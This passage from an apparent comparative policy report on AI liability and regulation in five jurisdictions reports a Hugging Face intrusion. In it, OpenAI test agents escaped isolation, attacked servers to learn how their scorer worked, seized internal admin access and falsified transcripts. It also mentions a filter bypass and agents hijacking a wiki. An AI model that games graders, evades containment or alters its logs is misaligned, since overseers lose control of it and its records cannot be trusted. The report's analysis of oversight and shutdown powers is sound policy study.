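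Politics narrows these options further. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, and courts do not review the Party's decisions. The Supreme People's Court says its AI guidance is meant to keep judgments in the correct political direction. Companies also have good reason not to sue the CAC if they need its approval for their next model.

Members of the public have even less influence. To challenge the CAC's approval of a model they thought dangerous, they would have to show a legal interest in the decision, which is hard before any injury. After a disaster, victims could seek state compensation, but would have to show that officials had acted unlawfully. For nuclear accidents, the State Council decided in 2007 that an operator would pay up to 300 million yuan and the state up to 800 million more. Frontier AI has no similar arrangement, so victims would bear any uncompensated losses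 unless the government chose to help.

### Industrial policy and enforcement

The government strongly wants the AI industry to grow. *People's Court Daily* puts the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and cites a forecast of more than 10 trillion by 2030. Dang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Supreme People's Court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that judges had respected the "margin for error" in innovation.

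Officials have nevertheless been strict about content. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. Industrial policy seems to have weakened compensation more than it has weakened censorship, probably because the government sees illegal content as a threat to itself.

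China controls what chatbots tell the public more tightly than the United States or the EU does, but the EU and three American states already require the largest frontier developers to publish or report how they manage catastrophic risks. A working group at Renmin University of China (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it describes Chinese regulation as a middle road between weak American rules and strong European ones. China has the officials, the technical tests and the power to keep a model off the market. It could extend those checks to weapons and loss of control by changing the filing standard, without waiting for a national AI law.

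## Are these lasting national traditions?

The Renmin group's contrast between weak American rules and strong European ones fits a popular theory that Americans sue, Europeans regulate, and East Asian governments guide their industries. A country would struggle to adopt another's way of managing AI risk if these are lasting traditions, but the differences could change within a few years if they come from passing circumstances.

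### How Americans regulate through lawyers

*Adversarial Legalism* (2001), by the Berkeley political scientist Robert Kagan, is the best-known account of the American habit. Kagan used the term for making policy, enforcing it and settling disputes through litigation that lawyers dominate. A Japanese or Dutch official might settle a question after quiet talks with industry, but in the United States the parties collect their own evidence, argue over it formally and can often take the result to a judge. In one of Kagan's examples, the Port of Oakland needed to deepen its harbour for larger ships, but lawsuits and overlapping permits, many about where to dump the mud, held up the work for years.

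Kagan explained this by a mismatch between what Americans want and how they are governed. They expect government to protect them from harm, but they distrust concentrated power. Congress therefore passed ambitious safety and environmental laws, divided the work among many agencies, and let citizens sue to enforce some of the rules.

Kagan described how Americans regulate as well as how they seek compensation, so his work gives little support to the idea that they sue *instead* of regulating. California's case against OpenAI fits his account well because a public official is asking a judge to change a company's safety practices.

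*Regulatory Encounters* (2000), which Kagan also edited, with Lee Axelrad, compared multinational companies' operations in the United States with their similar operations in countries such as Japan. The American rules were generally more adversarial and cost more to deal with, but often gave the public no more protection. The book covers only a few companies, and the researchers did not choose them at random.

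The EU may also be coming to rely more on private lawsuits. Daniel Kelemen argued in *Eurolegalism* (2011) that this is happening because Brussels has few staff to enforce its own rules and power there is divided. The new Product Liability Directive, which gives claimants disclosure rights and presumptions in their favor, is consistent with his argument. If Kelemen is right, adversarial legalism comes at least partly from fragmented government and can develop wherever power is divided.

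### Strict regulation changes sides

David Vogel argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that Europe had overtaken the United States in regulating new health and environmental risks strictly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was usually stricter. In 1978, for instance, it banned most aerosols containing ozone-destroying chemicals, well before the European Community did. From about 1990, Europe was more often stricter, as with genetically modified food and hormones in beef.

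Vogel's explanation was mostly political. Failures such as mad cow disease made Europeans demand more protection, while American politicians became too divided to pass major new laws. European officials also adopted the precautionary principle, which allows them to act before the science is settled, while American officials increasingly had to show stronger evidence of a risk. On this account, Europe's reputation for caution is only a few decades old.

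Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested whether the shift was real. Earlier researchers had mostly studied famous disputes or a single industry, an approach that tends to find dramatic differences. Hammitt and colleagues instead gathered 403 lists of risks from published sources and removed duplicates and entries that no government could regulate (such as a friend not appreciating a gift), leaving 2,878 distinct risks. They drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they looked up how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each risk and scored their relative strictness.

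Averaged over the 100 risks, there was no significant difference in strictness between Europe and the United States. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards stricter European regulation after about 1990, which weakly supports Vogel. But the most common pattern for an individual risk was no change in whether Europe, the United States or neither was stricter.

This seriously weakens the claim that Europeans are simply more cautious. It weakens Kagan's argument much less, because the scores measure how strict the rules were, not how often people sued. The United States could reach European levels of strictness through more legal conflict.

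The list of risks is also biased, because the researchers searched only English-language sources, mostly academic ones. The original entries included 7,758 about the United States but only 1,712 about Europe. An average over 100 risks also can't rule out a large difference on one of them, and the data end long before anyone was regulating frontier models. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, a summary of a later book edited by Wiener, Hammitt and others, conclude that each side applies precaution to some risks and not others. Europe could therefore be stricter on AI without being stricter on risks in general.

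### Why do few people sue in Japan?

In 1963 the Japanese legal scholar Takeyoshi Kawashima attributed his country's low litigation rate largely to a traditional preference for compromise. John Haley replied in *The Myth of the Reluctant Litigant* (1978) that the Japanese had sued more often per person before the Second World War than after it, when traditional values had presumably been stronger. Haley blamed a shortage of judges and lawyers, which made lawsuits slow and expensive. For decades the government let only about 500 people a year into the institute that trained both professions.

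Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato offered another explanation in *The Rational Litigant* (1989), which examined payments for traffic deaths. Victims' families generally received about what a court would have awarded. Because judges used standard formulas, both sides could predict the result and had little reason to pay for a trial. A liability system may therefore be working even where few people sue.

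Later events support the institutional explanation, but not completely. Tom Ginsburg and Glenn Hoetker, in *The Unreluctant Litigant?* (2006), compared Japanese prefectures during the 1990s, when civil suits increased quickly. They linked the increase to more lawyers and judges, simpler procedure and a weak economy, and found little need for a cultural explanation. But the number of lawyers then rose from about 17,000 in 2000 to about 42,000 in 2020, while new civil cases in the district courts peaked in 2009, during a wave of claims against consumer lenders, and then fell by more than a third. Having more lawyers evidently does not increase litigation unless people also have claims worth bringing.

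The traffic research is the most useful for AI. Settlements can replace trials only when people can predict how a judge would rule, and nobody can yet do that for cases involving an AI agent. METI's guidance on civil liability is partly meant to make such predictions possible.

Scholars have questioned similar arguments about culture elsewhere in East Asia. Hahm Pyong-choon wrote in 1967 that Korean tradition made people avoid the law, and Yang Kun challenged this in *Beyond the Hahm Theses* (1989). Korean courts now receive several times as many civil suits per head as Japanese courts, although the two countries count cases differently. In *Civil Justice in China* (1996), Philip Huang used county archives to show that civil disputes made up about a third of magistrates' cases under the Qing dynasty, although officials claimed to regard them as trivial. More recently, China's leaders pushed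 judges back towards mediation after decades of building up the courts, as Carl Minzner described in *China's Turn Against Law* (2011). This was a political decision that a later government could reverse.

Lawsuits have also led governments to create some of the administrative schemes that supposedly replace them. Between 1971 and 1973, victims of mercury poisoning and other industrial pollution won four famous cases in Japan. The government responded with a compensation system financed mainly by charges on polluters. Frank Upham argued in *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987) that officials preferred such systems because they kept social conflict under the bureaucracy's control.

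### What makes companies follow guidance?

Japanese ministries have long used administrative guidance, meaning requests that a company has no legal duty to obey. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal refused the trade ministry's request to cut steel production. The ministry threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave in. Haley thought that officials relied on guidance because their formal powers were weak. A 1993 law prohibited officials from punishing companies that decline to follow guidance.

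Korean governments of the 1960s and 1970s had similar leverage through the banks, which they controlled. China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, so its advice has formal power behind it. These governments resemble each other less in philosophy than in their control over something companies need.

A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that compliance comes through bidding for contracts and choosing suppliers. Yet the government admitted this year that some companies had not cooperated with its inquiries under the AI Promotion Act. These accounts can both be true, because a telecoms company that depends on official goodwill has much more reason to cooperate than a foreign AI developer that could do without Japanese government contracts.

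### Counting AI rules

Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions, whereas broader inventories of AI policy often list only whole laws and strategies. The researchers searched official documents in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan and Korea, for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They normally created one record for each relevant section of a document, and they also recorded when a full search found nothing.

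By 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues had found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of the provisions were legally binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18. Eight of Korea's 16 provisions were binding, but none of Japan's 25 were. Schwab and colleagues conclude that Asia-Pacific countries are not converging on a shared model. They think Korea is as far from Japan as either is from the EU, which is hard to reconcile with a single East Asian tradition.

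They also found that 113 of the 144 public bodies involved had existed before they took on AI. This suggests a more modest kind of tradition, in which governments give new problems to existing regulators.

These counts need to be read with care because a long document divided into many sections produces more records than a short, strict one. The researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so unsurprisingly the EU covers them best. They lacked fluent Korean readers and relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks. The study also leaves out the United States, China and all rules on defence.

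Its greatest limit here is that none of the four areas covers compensation. The researchers excluded court decisions, and an ordinary tort statute that does not single out AI would not count. As a result, a country could look almost unregulated even if its judges made developers pay for every injury.

Prabhakar and colleagues do include liability in their system for scoring the AI policies of eight jurisdictions, including all five compared here. An evaluator would gather a government's official documents up to a fixed date and score each detailed question from 1 to 5, citing the provision that supports the score. The questions fall under 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories. They have not yet scored any country in full, and the system still needs testing with several independent evaluators.

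Liability is one of three questions under one of four criteria in a category worth 20 per cent of the total, so its default weight is about 1.7 per cent. A country that rose from the lowest score to the highest on liability would gain less than 0.07 points on the five-point scale. The default also leaves out laws below the national level. For the United States, that excludes the three frontier AI laws and most tort law, which state judges have developed.

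In the one worked example, on legal force, the EU and Korea would each get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. A 5 requires "strong, clearly defined enforcement powers and penalties", so the score is generous to a Korean law with a maximum fine of about $20,000.

Official texts, scholarly proposals and enforcement records measure different things. Much of the theory of AI liability comes from American law professors, but no American legislature has adopted Weil's plan. Chinese scholars have drafted a licence for developing dangerous AI, but China has not enacted it. Counting articles would therefore measure what interests professors rather than what governments do. Enforcement is closer to what companies experience, but its records are incomplete. Korea's lack of fines during a grace period is no evidence of what the ministry will do later, and a settlement such as the one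 in Garcia's case can change a company's behaviour without producing a court judgment.

### Tradition, industry or politics?

At least three explanations could account for the present differences.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tradition | A country treats AI much as it treats other dangers | Officials in California sued OpenAI, while the European Commission sent formal requests for information | Korea modelled much of its AI law on Europe's |
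| Industrial position | Governments go easy on developers they want to keep or attract | France and Germany resisted binding rules for foundation models in 2023, when each had a promising start-up | California, home of several leading developers, was the first state to regulate them |
| Politics of the moment | Rules change after elections, scandals and accidents | Japan moved from voluntary rules to draft penalties within about 18 months | The EU kept its frontier-model rules on schedule when it delayed others in 2026 |

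Industrial position alone explains these differences poorly. Japan has no frontier developer to protect, yet its AI law contains no penalties. Schwab and colleagues noticed that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted some of the most demanding bills in their sample, while several countries with larger AI industries preferred voluntary rules. They suggest that regulatory ambition may fall as a country's AI industry grows, but say their data cannot show whether this is true. None of the four bills had passed, and drafting a strict bill requires little commitment.

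Tradition explains the form of a government's response better than its strictness. But after the Hugging Face break-in, California and Brussels each used the powers they already had, and several members of Congress proposed safety duties that would apply before any harm occurred. It is hard to tell whether the attorney general's response reflected a culture of litigation or the fact that a broad old statute was available and there was no AI regulator to turn to.

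The way these systems regulate other technologies is also evidence against a strong national tradition. All five require official approval before a company can sell a new medicine, including the United States, despite its reputation for litigation, and Japan, despite its reputation for informal regulation. The kind of danger and how well officials understand it seem to matter at least as much as the country.

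EU countries are adopting the new product liability rules at different times, which could help to separate the explanations. If claims rise first in the countries that adopt the rules first, procedure was holding people back from suing, but if claims stay rare everywhere, culture or cost becomes a better explanation. Researchers would have to wait several years, because the rules do not cover older products.

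If a Japanese or Korean company reached the AI frontier and that country's government then weakened its AI safety rules, without a change of leadership or a major accident, that would be fairly strong evidence that industrial position shapes the rules.

The influence of party politics is easier to test in the United States. Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in all three states that have passed frontier AI laws. If a Republican state passed a similar law, that would suggest the movement toward such laws depends less on which party is in power. If a state repealed its law after Democrats lost control, that would suggest it depends more on party.

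## How would each system handle a frontier-model disaster?

Three cases show how much the five systems differ in what officials and courts could do for people harmed by a frontier model. The first is a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The other two are hypothetical. In one, a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen that kills 3,000 people. In the other, a model causes a $1 trillion disaster, but its developer has only $50 billion.

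### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its security staff detected and stopped an intrusion that lasted from 11 to 13 July. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it said that AI agents were responsible but that it did not know which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

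OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own, and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI then invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked.

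Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran commands on its servers and copied four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services and tampered with some of OpenAI's own systems. Nobody appears to have been physically injured.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Its monitoring software raised an alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

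### What would the law have required?

The table applies the law in force on 5 December 2026 to all three cases.

| | Who looks for the risk? | Who decides what is acceptable? | Break-in by an unreleased model | Terrorist's misuse of a released model | Who might cover a loss the developer cannot pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developers | Developers, in published frameworks | Mostly afterwards, under older laws | Developers must follow their own frameworks; victims can sue | Congress, if it chooses |
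| EU | Developers and the AI Office | Developers, subject to the Commission | Disputed | The Commission can restrict the model beforehand; victims can sue | Member states, if they choose |
| Korea | Developers, with some help from a state institute | Developers, subject to the ministry | Probably no specific duty | Safety duties for the largest models; victims can sue | Government, if it chooses |
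| Japan | Developers | Developers | Officials can investigate and advise | No binding safety duty yet; victims can sue | Government, if it chooses |
| China | Developers and the internet regulator | The regulator, for public services | Hacking laws, afterwards | Checks before release, mainly for illegal content; victims can sue | Government, if it chooses |

None of these systems would clearly have required OpenAI to tell officials about the discovery of 5 July, when a report could have been most useful. If the law had treated the discovery as a reportable near miss, New York's future 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the intrusion. The EU code of practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have fallen on 10 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

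A report would have helped only if somebody understood it. OpenAI says the incident managers had missed the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and officials reading a summary might have missed it too. Still, a regulator could have asked why testing was about to resume.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model under test is disputed, but the Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part and which OpenAI sells, than over the unreleased model chiefly responsible. OpenAI says it never meant to release the latter, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI could reply that it was running a special test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the Commission gained its enforcement powers only after the break-in.

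Korea's AI Basic Act raises a similar question. It defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI, so a company could argue that it has not provided a model it uses only for research.

Hugging Face could have sued, but at least at first it worked with OpenAI on the investigation and accepted access to OpenAI's models for its own defence. Liability deters a company less if the victim prefers the company's help to a lawsuit. California's attorney general sued four months after the break-in, under laws that protect the public and not only Hugging Face.

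METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a developer's records. A company's logs are often the best evidence a claimant can get, and courts have had little reason until now to ask whether the product altered them. METR also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, whereas an official with legal powers could have set a wider one. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR says its report discloses any removal that was important to the conclusions.

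OpenAI also told the Commission about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts. TNW reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office, found the activity. A duty to report does little good when the company has not noticed the incident.

### A terrorist with a chatbot

At $10 million a life, the 3,000 deaths in the hypothetical pathogen attack are a $30 billion loss. The developer could pay that out of its $50 billion, so the victims' main problem would be proving their case.

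The families of people who died in an epidemic might not learn which model the terrorist had used. Hugging Face employs security specialists and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, yet it could not tell whose model had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. The families would have far less information.

Prevention therefore matters more here than compensation. On paper, the EU has the most suitable powers, because the Commission can examine a model for biological dangers and restrict it before anyone misuses it. China can keep a public chatbot off the market, and its 2023 measures also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and correct the model. That duty could cover instructions for a weapon, but the provider may not discover them until after the terrorist has read them.

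Yet the United States, which has no licensing law, has acted fastest against a released model. According to Perez, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that passed requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Someone demonstrated a way to bypass the safeguards, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a new filter to block the bypass method.

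This looks like a government managing risk before any harm occurs, but the government acted through export controls and did not publish its order or a specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. The order may have prevented a disaster, or it may only have interrupted a useful service for 19 days. Outsiders have no good way to tell which, and that is a serious defect in a power this strong.

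### A loss nobody can pay

The hypothetical developer's $50 billion would run out at 5,000 deaths. In the $1 trillion disaster, victims would probably get less than the full $50 billion, because secured lenders are usually paid first. The $950 billion the developer couldn't cover is about twelve times what TEPCO has received for compensation after Fukushima.

The choice between negligence and strict liability would hardly matter to these victims, because they could win a judgment under either rule but could not collect the money. In all five jurisdictions, they would have to hope for government relief, without knowing how much would come or when.

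Bankruptcy could also put a dangerous model up for sale. The model might be the failed developer's most valuable asset, and whoever managed the bankruptcy would normally try to sell it for as much as possible. None of the AI rules described so far covers whether the buyer must meet the seller's safety commitments, or who would pay the engineers guarding the model until it was sold. A government that wanted to manage this risk would need the power to take control of the model quickly, as banking regulators can with a failing bank.

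### Who can stop a model?

Perez studied how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents from a public database. Perez resolved disagreements between the models by a procedure registered in advance, and kept the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of those incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

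Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from government agencies' orders, 41 from court orders, 34 from cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers, and 32 from automatic cut-offs inside the system. Only 13 of the court orders came from private claims such as tort or contract. Lawsuits rarely halt a system that is already causing harm, though they may make companies more careful.

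Perez concludes that legal authority is usually the missing element. Of the 632 incidents that someone could have stopped if the means had existed, 506 lacked a legal power or duty and 126 lacked the technology. This result depends heavily on deepfakes and similar content, which the classification rules automatically counted as a legal gap. The result reverses for systems that acted with little supervision, where 30 of 35 incidents lacked the technology. That sample is small, and the two models gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible only 60 per cent of the time, but this second result is the better guide to a frontier-model disaster.

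In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had both the authority and the ability to stop the test on 27 June, but its staff decided they did not need to, so neither explanation fits. An official with the legal power to halt the model would have made the same mistake without better information.

The legal powers themselves have gaps. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but this is for the people operating the system, not for officials, and the rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". That wording suits a product on sale, but it does not clearly allow the Commission to halt a model that the developer has never released.

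Korea has the most direct emergency power, under a 2020 law on information technology. The head of any central government agency can ask a company to shut down an AI system to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. This could apply to an AI agent attacking a hospital, but probably not to one stealing code. Perez doubts the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every agency and no organisation is dedicated to exercising it.

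Chinese regulators can suspend a service, and the July 2026 rules on human-like companions require providers to limit or stop their services when they discover a major security threat. These measures apply to services, so a model running inside a laboratory could continue. Japan's AI law contains no power to halt a model.

American AI laws do not let officials halt a running model either. A judge could order a halt in a case like California's against OpenAI, but only after hearing the parties or at least receiving a request. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident of a type the bill defines and would require the developer to preserve the model and its records for investigators.

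Shutting down a model can also take longer than the term "kill switch" suggests. OpenAI began containing the incident on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models. On 29 July it found and shut down another version. Outsiders would find it much harder than OpenAI to confirm that every copy had been shut down. A shutdown order also cannot undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a payment or publishing a stolen file.

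Perez therefore proposes that the law require ways to stop an agent at several points, including its access to outside tools and the servers it runs on. Public authorities would have emergency powers over infrastructure, such as cloud computing, and a right to the evidence they need to use those powers. This approach is more promising than a single off switch at the developer's office, especially if somebody has stolen the model. It would require great care, because cutting off a cloud provider could disable hospitals and banks unconnected to the attack.

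### Do compute thresholds still catch the strongest models?

Korea and the three American states set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, which once seemed high enough to single out the most capable models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some fell well below the threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on similar remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

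Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations in training. The threshold may therefore cover the very largest models but miss others close behind. A developer could have to publish a safety framework for its biggest model but have no duties under the same law for a smaller one that was nearly as dangerous.

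IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, California's law would not have covered the break-in even with a broader definition of an incident. But McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much computing power its rivals use, so the claim is weak evidence about OpenAI's models.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations, the level the EU already uses. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the advice somewhat more credible. The lower threshold should cover many of the models that the American states miss, but it too will miss more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes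 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. The Commission can also extend its rules to dangerous models below the threshold, so the EU is better prepared for this than Korea or the American states, provided that it finds out about those models.

Size probably did not make the model behind the break-in dangerous. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but trained to be more persistent and to work with other agents, so no compute threshold could have separated the two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, along with other measurements. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model skills such as writing code. A limit based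 on loss alone could therefore also miss the difference between the two models.

A threshold still helps officials decide which companies to visit first, but it is a poor way to decide which of their models are safe to ignore. Ball's suggestion to regulate the company instead of the model would fit this evidence better, because an inspector could then ask about a small model with unusual training.

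### Unreleased models and foreign developers

Anthropic's figures also show that companies' unreleased models can be well ahead of their public ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Laws that start to apply when a model reaches the market or the public, as in Europe and China, may therefore come too late for the most capable models.

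California's confidential summaries of the risks from internal use are the main exception, but the developer writes them, and the law still uses the 10^26 threshold. Employees may be a better source of information. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU has set up a confidential channel for technology workers to report illegal conduct and is adding 38 people to the AI Office. Workers could use the channel to tell officials about a dangerous internal model, though it would be more useful if the Act clearly covered such models.

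The leading developers are American or Chinese, which makes a disaster harder for Korea, Japan and the EU to handle. Schwab and colleagues write that such jurisdictions must govern models built by companies they cannot "license or tax". Tools such as the EU's turnover-based fines and Korea's requirement for a local representative work best against a company that wants to keep its customers in those markets.

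It is unclear whether such rules make models safer outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just supply more paperwork in Europe. Other researchers argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. This second argument is more convincing for changes to how a developer trains its model than for a filter, which the developer could turn off outside Europe.

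Even a complete ban would protect a country only from the model's use within its borders. If Japan blocked a model, a terrorist could still use it in another country to start an epidemic that reached Tokyo. By contrast, the American order of June 2026 had effects abroad. It removed two models from users in Seoul, Tokyo and Brussels, whose governments had not asked for it.

A country may therefore suffer losses caused by a laboratory it has no power to inspect. If a fifth of a $1 trillion disaster fell on Japan, it would lose $200 billion, four times the hypothetical developer's entire assets, and Japanese victims would have to share those assets with everyone else. Japan's government would have a strong reason to examine the model beforehand but no power to enter a laboratory in California. Congress could give American officials that power, but American taxpayers would not have to cover Japan's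 losses.
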